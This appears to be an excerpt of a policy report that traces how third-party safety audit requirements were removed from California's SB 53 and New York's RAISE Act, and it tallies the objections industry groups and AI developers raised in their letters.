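In its results, the Assembly Appropriations Committee wrote "with author's amendments" for several of Wiener's other bills but only "as amended" for SB 53. This is weak evidence that the committee made the change and that Wiener did not volunteer it, although he may have accepted it in advance.

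Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic had given technical assistance, and Wiener had held talks with TechNet. When the newspaper asked who had requested particular edits, a spokesperson said that the office was "unable to answer these questions".

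When the bill returned to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 11 September, the committee wrote that legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns" and listed the removal of the audit requirement as the first change. So at least one opponent had probably objected to the audit, but the committee didn't say who or on what grounds.

If the shortage of auditors was the reason, removing the clause in 2025 was premature. Companies would have had more than four years before they had to hire an auditor, and the legislature could have postponed the requirement in 2029 if there still weren't enough qualified auditors. An opponent might reply that legislators rarely repeal a requirement once it is law, but that objection applies to an audit requirement at any time, even when there are enough auditors.

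The coalition's July letter had asked for many of the other changes:

| The coalition's request in July | The bill on 5 September |
|---|---|
| Cover models according to risk, not the developer's size | Not done; the revenue threshold rose |
| Limit the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Done; the Department of Technology advises the legislature instead |
| Simplify the overlapping definitions of risk | Largely done |
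| Require less detail in safety protocols | Done |
| Accept existing model cards (documents describing a model) in place of new transparency reports | Largely done |
| Punish only deliberate or reckless false statements | Partly done; reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Stop classing contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Went further; contractors lost their protection |
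| Allow more time to investigate incidents | Partly done; the 15-day limit stayed, but developers can amend a report |
| Give companies 60 days to correct a violation | Not done |
| Allow companies to redact more kinds of information | Not done |

The loss of the audit was more serious because contractors also lost protection. The coalition had suggested a new term, "covered person", that would have included both employees and contractors. The final bill protected only certain employees, and the committee noted that this excluded outside testers and auditors. An outside tester who found that Tamarack was ignoring its protocol could no longer rely on SB 53 for protection when she reported it.

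The September amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $10 million limit had applied only to a company that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. The July version also capped penalties for minor, unknowing violations at $10,000 and gave companies 30 days to correct the first one. The September version had a single limit of $1 million for all violations, with the amount depending on severity, and no correction period. The amendment was therefore a large concession to companies on the worst conduct, but it arguably left them more exposed to penalties for paperwork violations.

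The final bill still required the largest developers to follow their protocols, which it now called frontier AI frameworks. They also had to explain how they used outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in each transparency report how much outside evaluators had been involved. But the bill no longer required anyone independent to check whether developers were following their frameworks. Transformer wrote that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company reporting it.

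### Who still opposed the bill

All six groups listed as opponents in July were still listed on 11 September, along with three new ones. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. But CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote a new letter about the 5 September version and remained opposed unless legislators amended it further. These three had opposed SB 53 before it contained an audit requirement and still opposed it after the requirement was removed, so the audit can't have been their main reason.

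They thanked Wiener for the improvements, but their first concern was still scope. Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million had moved the bill further from what they wanted. They overstated the problem by writing that the bill covered powerful models only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. Developers below that figure were exempt from the main duties, but those that had trained a frontier model still had to publish basic information about it and report serious incidents.

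The groups complained that the bill did not clearly free developers from responsibility for models that others had substantially modified. This was a milder version of their liability argument against SB 1047. They also objected to whistleblower rules that applied to only one industry and to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

The three groups gave trade secrets more prominence than in July, naming them in a heading alongside cybersecurity and national security, but most of the passage under it was about security. The bill now required large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they used internally, and the groups feared that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries. On trade secrets, they argued that not requiring disclosure of sensitive information at all would be better than making companies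 justify each redaction. The passages the committee reprinted didn't mention auditors, which the bill no longer required.

### Why Anthropic supported it

Anthropic was the only major developer to support SB 53 publicly. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. It also praised the bill for exempting smaller companies, the feature CalChamber and its allies liked least.

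Anthropic and several rivals already published safety protocols and detailed reports on their models, but any of them could stop at any time. Anthropic's main argument was that as models became more powerful, companies might be tempted to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with each other, and a law that bound them all would reduce that temptation. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in such a law, since it would make rivals bear costs that Anthropic was already paying.

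Anthropic wrote that SB 53 implemented "trust but verify" through disclosure instead of the prescriptive technical mandates in SB 1047. That description gives the final bill too much credit. Publishing a protocol lets outsiders see what a company has promised, and the ban on misleading statements gives the company a reason to be honest. But the working group had written that transparency was not sufficient without outside assessment, and Anthropic had complained in 2024 that the public couldn't verify whether companies followed their safety plans.

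Anthropic appears on the committee's list of supporters in September but not in July, so its registered support came after the audit requirement was removed. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic supported the bill because of the removal. The company had been willing to support SB 1047 with its audit requirement, and had promised outside reviews of its own compliance. The late amendments to SB 53 also changed much else, and Anthropic didn't mention audits in its letter to the committee.

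The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

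## New York's RAISE Act: cost, state-by-state rules and the dropped audit

In June 2025, New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement that had been in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act since March. California's legislators dropped one from their own AI safety bill almost three months later. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, later said that the industry had refused to accept the requirement. In their public letters, the Act's opponents wrote mostly about liability, the burden on start-ups and the prospect of fifty different state laws.

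### When the audit left the bill

New York reprints a bill each time legislators amend it and adds a letter to its number, so the prints show when legislators removed the audit requirement. Bores's bill reached its first Assembly committee on 5 March 2025, according to Open States, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate's copy on 27 March.

As first printed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Its audit clause closely followed SB 1047's on access to records, the contents of the report and publication in redacted form. As under SB 1047, the auditor would have had to judge both whether the company kept its promises and whether its models created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", because the same section banned releasing a model that did.

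New York's audit requirement would have given developers much less time to prepare than California's. It would have begun when the Act took effect, 90 days after becoming law. If Governor Kathy Hochul had signed that version in December 2025, developers would have needed auditors from March 2026, whereas SB 53's audit clause would have given them until 2030. The New York bill didn't require any agency to write rules for auditors, who only had to follow "best practices".

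The second version, the A print, kept the audit clause almost word for word, according to the New York State Senate's text. The B print of 9 June removed the clause, and both houses passed that version three days later.

| Version | Date | Annual audit | Maximum fine (first violation; later ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First print | 5 March 2025 (Assembly); 27 March (Senate) | Yes | 5 percent; 15 percent of the computing cost of the company's frontier models |
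| A print | 16 May (Assembly); 3 June (Senate) | Yes | $10 million; $30 million |
| B print | 9 June; passed 12 June | No | $10 million; $30 million |
| As signed | 19 December | No; same text as the B print | $10 million; $30 million |
| As amended | March 2026 | No | $1 million; $3 million |

The New York State Senate's B print also made voluntary audits harder. The first two versions required a safety protocol to be specific enough for the company or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed it. The B print replaced this with vaguer wording about enabling the company or a third party to comply with the Act. Under the earlier wording, Tamarack could not have met the requirement by promising "appropriate testing". The B print also dropped the bill's whistleblower protections, so employees lost a safe way to report what an auditor might have found.

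In June 2025, eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* wrongly listed third-party audits among the requirements of the bill that had just passed. California's Assembly committee made the same mistake a month later. An entry in Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lists audits, but it describes the A print, which did require them.

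### The industry's refusal

Bores told a reporter that he consulted large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, while drafting and redrafting the bill. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, he said those negotiations led to the removal of provisions the industry refused to accept, such as third-party audits.

This is the most direct evidence from either state that developers themselves opposed a mandatory audit, but it is one side's account of private talks, and Bores had an interest in showing he had compromised. The article doesn't report which companies refused or why. Anthropic took part in the talks, but a year earlier it had been willing to support SB 1047 with the audit requirement included, so we can't assume it was among those that refused.

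The reason could have been cost, the short timetable, fear of what auditors would publish, or secrecy. The timetable would have been a good reason, but the coalition that opposed the bill did not mention a shortage of auditors in its May letter. One of its members, BSA, soon made that argument against California's register of auditors.

### What the letters objected to

Chamber of Progress and eight other signatories, including SIIA, BSA, CCIA and NetChoice, wrote to legislative leaders on 12 May 2025, when the bill was still in its first print. Their *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025) cited the audit clause, § 1421(4), and called requirements like it "significant barriers to entry" for new developers without the resources of large ones. It also objected to liability for misuse by others, the fines, and possible conflicts with federal and other states' rules, but didn't mention trade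 secrets.

The table shows what each objector raised. For people and groups that reporters quoted, it covers only the published remarks.

| Objector and date | Version in print | Audits | Penalties or liability | Cost or innovation | Secrecy | Conflict between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York coalition, 12 May | First | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CCIA, 3 June | A | Only by endorsing the coalition's letter | Yes | Yes | No | Only by endorsing the coalition's letter |
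| AI Alliance, 10 June | B | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's Jack Clark, 13 June | B | No | No | Risk to smaller companies | No | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz's Anjney Midha, 13 June | B | No | No | Foreign rivals | No | Objects to a state bill |
| NetChoice, 17 June | B | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, first |
| Tech:NYC, 18 June | B | No | No | New York's position in AI | No | No |
| Leading the Future, November | B | No | No | Slower progress; China | No | Yes |

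CCIA (2025) focused on liability in its letter of 3 June. It opposed a clause that stopped developers from using contracts to pass their liability under the Act to users. Open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for what users do, and CCIA argued that open-source developers couldn't function without such disclaimers.

The B print removed that clause six days later and added that a developer could argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. But when CCIA (2025) asked Hochul for a veto on 17 June, it still complained that the bill would eliminate the legal protections developers relied on. Like the CalChamber coalition in 2024, CCIA seems to have been objecting in part to a provision that had already been removed.

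In a letter the day after the B print appeared, the AI Alliance (2025) predicted that the Act would amount to a ban on releasing large open-source models in New York. It also called the safety protocol "busy work" and the computing threshold a poor measure of danger. The B print had narrowed the definition of critical harm so that a third party's misuse counted only if it was foreseeable, the developer's activities were a substantial factor, and better design or security could have prevented it. The Alliance fairly called these concepts untested, but they limited a developer's responsibility far more than its letter suggested.

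The coalition also objected that the first print set fines as a percentage of spending on computing power, which it said penalised the resources that drive research. The A print replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The maximum fines stayed the same for a company that had spent $200 million training frontier models. The maximum first fine fell from $50 million to $10 million for a company that had spent $1 billion, and rose from $5.5 million to $10 million for one that had spent $110 million. The change therefore favoured the largest developers over the newcomers the coalition said it was worried about.

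Dropping the audit didn't win over the groups that had attacked it. NetChoice and CCIA, which had joined the May letter, asked Hochul to veto the bill after the audit was removed. So did Chamber of Progress, which complained in its letter that the bill had no clear policy rationale, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Much the same complaint had appeared in the May letter.

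Two other objections were about outside checks. In Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, investors warned that "comprehensive auditing requirements" and liability would stop individuals and small teams from releasing open-source models. That was wrong even for the versions with an audit, which covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page asking for a veto, said compliance could require "external review". But the page also discussed a $5 million minimum cost for models copied from larger ones. The B print had added that minimum to the definition of a frontier model, and it required no external review.

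### What a $1 million audit would cost

The cost argument is most convincing about an audit's fixed costs, which weigh most on companies with little revenue. The bill's first print made this problem worse by defining large developers by their spending on training rather than their revenue. A start-up that had put $150 million of investors' money into a frontier model would have needed an annual audit even if it had not yet sold anything.

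Suppose an audit costs $1 million. Neither the coalition's letter nor the sponsor's later memo on restoring outside checks gives a price.

| Annual cost | Company with $100 million in revenue | Company with $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million audit, as a share of revenue | 1 percent | 0.2 percent |
| The same audit, as a share of profit at a 10 percent margin | 10 percent | 2 percent |
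| Maximum first fine of $10 million, as a share of revenue | 10 percent | 2 percent |

The audit is five times as heavy a burden on the smaller company, so the coalition was right that a fixed cost favours large firms. But the Act would cover the smaller company only if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and one audit would cost less than 1 percent of that. Audits would recur every year, so ten of them could cost up to a tenth as much as the original training, though a company that stays at the frontier will probably train more models in that time.

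The result depends heavily on the assumed price. At $10 million, the smaller company would spend a tenth of its revenue on the audit every year, and the coalition's argument would be strong. The price could vary widely under the same clause, because a review of board minutes and staff interviews should cost much less than one that includes the company's technical systems.

A small developer might spend far more preparing for an audit than it pays the auditor. Its safety researchers would have to take time to answer the auditor's questions, and it would probably pay lawyers to prepare for a report that could publicly list violations. The Attorney General could use those findings to seek a fine ten times the price of our example audit.

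Much of that extra cost would come from the Act's standard of "unreasonable risk", which an auditor and a company could easily interpret differently. SB 53's audit clause reduced this problem by having auditors check only whether a company had substantially complied with its own protocol. New York could have narrowed the audit in the same way instead of removing it.

The coalition's claims about delay are much weaker. Its letter described the audit as part of a "pre-deployment" regime and suggested that developers might need approval before releasing or updating a model. The bill required no such approval, and an auditor couldn't block a release. A company would have needed only one audit a year, however many models it released.

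The coalition also cited New York's 2,000 AI start-ups, but didn't name any that had spent enough on training for the Act to cover it. The American Innovators Network claimed that the $100 million threshold included all the research a company did over its lifetime, so "every startup will eventually be covered". Spending did add up over the years, but only spending on frontier models counted, and the B print limited it to each model's final training run. A start-up that trained only small models of its own would never have reached the threshold.

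The group had a slightly better point about distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The Act counted some distilled models as frontier models even if they cost little more than $5 million to train. But a company that made only such models would have needed to train about twenty of them before the Act covered it.

Start-ups might still suffer indirectly if large developers raised their prices or stopped publishing models. A $1 million audit would hardly affect the prices of a company with billions in revenue. The AI Alliance's worry about losing open models was more serious, but it arose from the rules on risk and misuse, not the audit requirement.

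The American Innovators Network also argued that many developers already followed safety protocols and worked with outside researchers, so the Act duplicated what they were doing. If so, complying would cost those developers relatively little.

### The sponsors' reply on small companies

Anthropic had taken no official position on the Act when it passed, but its co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. Gounardes said this criticism "misses the mark" because he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*.

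Gounardes was right about most start-ups, but a company could spend $100 million on training and still have few staff and little revenue. For such a company, a $10 million fine would be a much bigger threat than a $1 million audit. Clark made his remark after the audit requirement was dropped, so it can't have been about the audit.

The 2026 amendments largely settled this dispute by limiting the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. A $1 million audit would cost a company that size less than 0.2 percent of its revenue, but by then New York had dropped the audit requirement.

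### Fifty laws or one

Hedger (2025), NetChoice's policy director, listed differing state laws first among his objections in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*. He argued that a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws" would make compliance a nightmare and put New York companies at a disadvantage. AI developers offer the same model across the country, so each new state law can add reporting forms, deadlines and definitions for a single product.

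Audits could make a patchwork of state laws expensive. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on auditors if all fifty states required their own $1 million audit, but 0.2 percent if every state accepted the same report. The cost therefore depends less on how many states require audits than on whether they accept each other's.

The conflict between state laws that NetChoice described in June 2025 did not yet exist, because neither California nor New York had a frontier safety law. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 didn't yet contain its safety rules.

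In its May letter, the coalition objected that the first print seemed to apply to developers with no direct business ties to New York. That reading was reasonable because the print had no clause limiting where it applied. The A print added one, restricting the Act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

California's SB 53, signed in September, gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while the RAISE Act gave them 72 hours. A company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. A bigger difference was that New York banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk and California did not. A company could still obey both laws, but New York's ban would in effect limit what it could release nationally, unless it was willing to withhold the model from New York.

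Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the Act "yet another stupid, stupid state level AI bill" that would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. The Act would have covered Chinese models deployed in New York if their developers met the thresholds, but those developers could have avoided it by staying out of the state. That is harder for an American company with customers there.

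### Hochul copies California

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. The legislature delivered the RAISE Act to Governor Kathy Hochul on 9 December, according to Open States. Two days later, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her draft of the changes crossed out the entire Act and replaced it with nearly the same text as SB 53. President Trump was then preparing an executive order to stop states from regulating AI.

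Hochul approved the Act on 19 December, according to the date BillTrack50 gives for her approval memo. She signed the B print of the bill, and the legislature replaced its text the following year. The amending bill, as printed by the New York State Assembly, adopted California's main definitions, its $500 million revenue threshold and its duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It also allowed redactions for trade secrets much as California did, cut the maximum fines by 90 percent and dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

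Like California's law, the new text requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and describe their use of outside assessors, but it doesn't require an outside audit of their compliance.

The audit had been dropped from the bill six months earlier, so Hochul can't have removed it. But New York copied SB 53 just after California had removed a 2030 audit requirement from it. If California had kept that requirement, New York might well have adopted it too.

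New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for later violations, compared with California's limit of $1 million. Large developers must also register with the state and share the cost of running the office that oversees them. That office opened its registration portal in November 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

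Matching California seems to have satisfied at least one critic, Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry. In June, the group had warned that the Act and several other bills would "squander" New York's lead in AI (Tech:NYC, 2025). After the signing, its president, Samuels, thanked Hochul and wrote that "coordination matters" in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*.

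### The campaign against Bores

Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress. In November 2025, five months after the audit requirement was dropped from the RAISE Act, the PAC's leaders called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race, according to Newsio's *AI industry backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025).

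The spending continued after Hochul aligned the Act with California's law. By February 2026, the super PAC had raised more than $125 million and spent $1 million on an advertisement about Bores's past work at the data company Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) put the total spent attacking him at $1.1 million that month and reported that a group backed by Anthropic was spending $450,000 to help him.

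Bores lost the primary in June by a few thousand votes. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Micah Lasher, another candidate in the race, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The super PAC's spending shows how much it wanted to discourage state regulation, but we can't infer its view of auditors from an advertisement about Palantir.

### New York tries again

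Gounardes introduced a separate bill in May 2026 to restore an annual outside audit. According to *Require Outside AI Audits*, from the bill tracker Smith Moses, verifiers would assess whether large developers had followed their own frameworks, whether their redactions were lawful and whether their public statements matched the findings. Companies could choose their own verifiers until 2029, when the state would start requiring accredited ones.

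In his memo, Gounardes argued that nobody could confirm that companies were following their safety plans, and that a company might cut corners because it believed its rivals were doing so. He compared the proposed audit to the audited financial statements that companies already publish. The comparison is useful on cost, because large companies treat a financial audit as a normal expense. But it is less useful on method, because financial auditors have detailed accounting standards and private companies generally don't have to publish audited accounts.

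The patchwork argument has since become less hypothetical. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to a press release from the California State Senate. If New York adopted its own accreditation system, a developer might have to hire a second auditor unless one firm could satisfy both states. Gounardes's bill doesn't specify whether New York would accept another state's audit.

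In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed a broader "RAISE Act 2.0". It would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate the safety practices and risk assessments of companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If an annual examination cost $1 million, three years of examinations would cost such a company less than 0.3 percent of that spending. The bill would also let the state limit the computing power developers use for training, which could cost them far more than the examinations.

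## How often trade secrecy was the main objection

Trade secrecy was rarely a main objection. Thirteen letters and statements about the three American bills can be fully compared. Trade secrecy was central in one, while cost, vagueness and the level of government were each central in seven. Only one of the thirteen used secrecy to argue against an audit. Eleven other documents were compared only for secrecy, which was central in one of them, Google's paper on the European Code.

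### What researchers have counted

No published study appears to have counted the objections made to these four texts. The closest study is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which counts the evidence cited in public comments on AI to US federal regulators. Civil society groups cited every type of evidence at two to three times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were the most likely to refer to their own research.

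Those figures measure how well companies supported their arguments, not which arguments they made. The study also notes that industry has other ways to influence policy, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress, so written comments show only "what AI industry actors are willing to put down on paper". This limitation applies to any count of letters.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) follows the objections to a California bill that made companies disclose information about their training data. The first complaints included weak protection for trade secrets, technical feasibility and vague definitions. Legislators then replaced a required "description" with "a high-level summary". Later opponents mostly argued that the bill should cover only high-risk systems and that it defined AI too broadly. Trade secrecy is an unsurprising objection to a disclosure bill, and the paper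 doesn't count how many opponents raised it.

Secondary sources can also get the positions wrong. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists supporters and opponents of SB 1047 without their reasons, and puts OpenAI among the supporters, although the subject line of OpenAI's letter ends with "OPPOSE".

### The coding rules

The unit is one document by one speaker on one version of a text. The count includes only documents that object to a text or ask for changes, which excludes Anthropic's 2025 letter supporting SB 53. Each objection falls into one of eight categories:

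- **Liability:** responsibility for harm, penalties and enforcement.
- **Cost:** the expense of complying, or damage to innovation, start-ups or the economy.
- **Scope:** which companies and models the law covers.
- **Vagueness:** unclear terms or standards.
- **Level of government:** a preference for federal rules, or conflict between jurisdictions.
- **Auditor shortage:** too few qualified auditors, or no standards for them to apply.
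- **Security:** disclosure would help attackers.
- **Trade secrecy:** disclosure would help competitors or expose confidential business information.

This report classes an objection as central if it comes first in the body of a document, has its own heading, or must be resolved before the developer will support the bill. Any other objection that appears in the document is classed as present, and one that doesn't appear is classed as absent. A passage that contains two arguments can count in two categories. The report also records whether each objection is to the audit clause, a reporting provision or the rest of the bill.

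A condition counts as central only if the author singles it out, because otherwise every small request in an "oppose unless amended" letter would be central. Open source has no category of its own because people objected on its behalf for different reasons. Complaints that developers would be held responsible for modified copies of their models count as liability objections, and complaints that start-ups would lose access to models count as cost objections.

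### One letter, line by line

The May 2025 coalition letter on New York's RAISE Act is a useful example because it is short and cites by number the audit clause it opposes. The text is in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*.

| Passage, in order | Category | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction: the bill creates obstacles to innovation and unworkable burdens | Cost | Whole bill |
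| Heading: the Act will harm New York's technology sector | Cost (central) | Whole bill |
| Annual audits, and perhaps official approval, add delay and keep out newcomers | Cost | Audit clause |
| New York's AI start-ups, including 35 worth over $1 billion each, are at risk | Cost | Whole bill |
| Developers improve models by rapid testing, which rigid rules before release would slow | Cost | Rules before release |
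| Developers would answer for other people's misuse of their models | Liability | Rest of the bill |
| Fines rise with spending on computing power and with staff numbers | Liability | Rest of the bill |
| The bill treats developers like a carmaker responsible for every accident | Liability | Rest of the bill |
| The bill is premature and lacks a clear goal or rationale | None | Whole bill |
| The bill exempts Empire AI, a university research project, which undermines the case for regulating anyone else | Scope | Rest of the bill |
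| Heading: the harms of the Act are "all too real" | Cost (central) | Whole bill |
| Compliance takes resources away from research | Cost | Whole bill |
| The bill reaches developers with no direct business ties to New York | Scope | Whole bill |
| New York would become a national regulator and might conflict with other governments | Level of government | Whole bill |
| Lawmakers should target misuse and enforce existing laws instead | None | Whole bill |

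Cost is therefore the letter's main objection, though it also raises liability, scope and the level of government. It doesn't mention trade secrets, security, vagueness or a shortage of auditors. Calling the liability standard "exceptionally broad" doesn't count as an objection to vagueness, because a broad rule can still be clear.

The letter has three passages on liability and one on the audit, but the audit comes first among its specific complaints. That placement makes this the most prominent objection to an audit clause in the thirteen documents.

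### The count for the American bills

Eight of the documents concern SB 1047. Four came from the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce: its March and May 2024 letters (published by CCIA and SIIA), its floor alert and its veto request. The other four came from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the AI Alliance.

Four of the documents concern SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted letters from Chamber of Progress and the CalChamber coalition in July, and one from CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet in September. The fourth is OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, which didn't name the bill. The New York letter brings the total to thirteen.

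Each cell below gives the number of documents in which an objection was central, then present, then absent.

| Objection | SB 1047 (8 documents) | SB 53 (4) | RAISE Act (1) | All (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 6 / 0 |
| Level of government | 6 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 2 / 4 |
| Vagueness | 5 / 0 / 3 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 7 / 1 / 5 |
| Liability | 5 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 6 / 4 / 3 |
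| Scope | 1 / 5 / 2 | 3 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 7 / 2 |
| Security | 0 / 2 / 6 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 3 / 8 |
| Trade secrecy | 0 / 2 / 6 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 4 / 8 |
| Auditor shortage | 0 / 1 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 12 |

Five of the thirteen documents raised trade secrecy, and none put it first. All thirteen raised cost in some form, eleven raised scope, ten raised liability, and nine raised the level of government. The only letter that made trade secrecy central was the September 2025 letter on SB 53, which named trade secrets in its third heading.

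Trade secrecy came up more often in the SB 53 debate (three of four documents) than in the SB 1047 debate (two of eight), probably because SB 53 was mainly a disclosure law. In four of those five documents, the concern was material that companies would have to publish or send to the state, or that whistleblowers might reveal. Only Andreessen Horowitz's objection was about an audit, and the firm was worried about public records requests, not leaks by the auditor.

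Eight of the thirteen documents responded to a bill that required an audit at the time, but only two of them mentioned the audit. Both objected to its cost. Andreessen Horowitz also raised confidentiality and the lack of standards for auditors to apply. BSA and CalChamber argued at more length that auditors weren't ready, but they were responding to a different bill, which proposed a register of auditors in California.

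### Does the ranking hold?

The CalChamber coalition wrote four of the eight documents on SB 1047 and often reused its own text, so counting each letter separately gives it too much weight. The next table counts a coalition once per bill and uses the strongest position it gave each objection in any letter. The last column counts only documents written while a mandatory audit was in the bill. All figures are for central objections.

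| Objection | All 13 documents | Each coalition once per bill (9) | Audit in the bill (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Level of government | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Vagueness | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Liability | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Scope | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Security | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Trade secrecy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Auditor shortage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trade secrecy ranks near the bottom in every column, and it wasn't central in any of the eight documents written while the bill included an audit. Cost ties for first with two other objections in the full count, but clearly leads when each coalition counts once.

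Counting security and trade secrecy as one objection changes the results little. The combined objection is central in two of the thirteen documents instead of one, still fewer than the objection about scope. It still appears in five documents, because every document that raised one of the two arguments also raised the other. Chamber of Progress, for example, warned about both competitors and malicious actors when it objected to transparency reports. Companies and their allies seem to have treated the two arguments as a pair, though they gave security more prominence on SB 53.

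A few of the coding decisions were close. In four of the CalChamber letters, a single heading describes SB 1047's rules as both vague and too broad, and the count includes these headings only under vagueness. If they also counted as scope, scope would be central in eight of the thirteen documents and move from fifth place to first. This is a good reason not to give much weight to the ranking among the leading objections.

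The coalition's July 2025 letter on SB 53 was the hardest to classify for secrecy. The coalition asked to redact more kinds of confidential information and warned that people could abuse the whistleblower rules in ways that affected trade secrets. That warning opened a section, but the heading named whistleblowers, so secrecy counts as present rather than central. Classifying it as central would raise the number of central cases from one to two.

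In its 2024 letter, OpenAI cited "national security" as a reason for federal rules. A quick reader could mistake this for a warning that disclosure would help attackers.

### Developers alone

Nine documents came from developers, including the two OpenAI letters counted above. The other seven are Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047, Google's two-page summary and Microsoft's paper on the European Code, and Meta's papers of May, September and October 2025 on the Code or the AI Act. The count includes no developer's own letter on the RAISE Act.

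The table covers secrecy and outside checks only. An outside check here means either an audit or an external evaluation.

| Text | Documents | Secrecy central | Secrecy present | Secrecy absent | Objects to the outside check | Uses secrecy against the outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| SB 53 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| European Code | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
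| Total | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Five of the nine documents raised secrecy, and four of those five were European. The rules probably explain this difference more than the companies do, because the European rules required developers to document their models and summarise their training data. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote all four American documents, and Google, Microsoft and Meta wrote all five European ones, so the table can't show whether the difference comes from the law or from the companies' habits.

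Secrecy was the main objection only in Google's paper. That classification is debatable because the relevant heading was about the Code's disclosure rules, but most of Google's complaints under it were about commercial secrets. Google was also the only developer to cite secrecy as a reason to oppose outside assessors. Microsoft and Anthropic objected to outside checks for other reasons.

The main American objections were not about trade secrecy. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI first argued that regulation should be federal. In its 2025 letter, it began by asking California to align state rules with emerging global standards and avoid duplicating them. Anthropic's first objection in 2024 was to enforcement before harm had occurred, and it raised leaked intellectual property only in a minor request about whistleblowers. Anthropic had promised its support if the legislature made all its changes,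 so that request would also count as a main objection if every condition for support did.

Four other documents on the RAISE Act, from CCIA, the AI Alliance, NetChoice and Tech:NYC, don't mention trade secrets. With these, the American documents and the developers' papers, the total number of documents checked for secrecy arguments is 24. Secrecy was central in two, present but not central in eight, and absent from fourteen. If every request in a conditional letter counted as central, Anthropic's July 2024 letter and the coalition's July 2025 letter would raise the two to four. Two of the 24 documents, from Andreessen Horowitz and Google, cited secrecy as a reason to oppose an outside check.

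### Limits of the count

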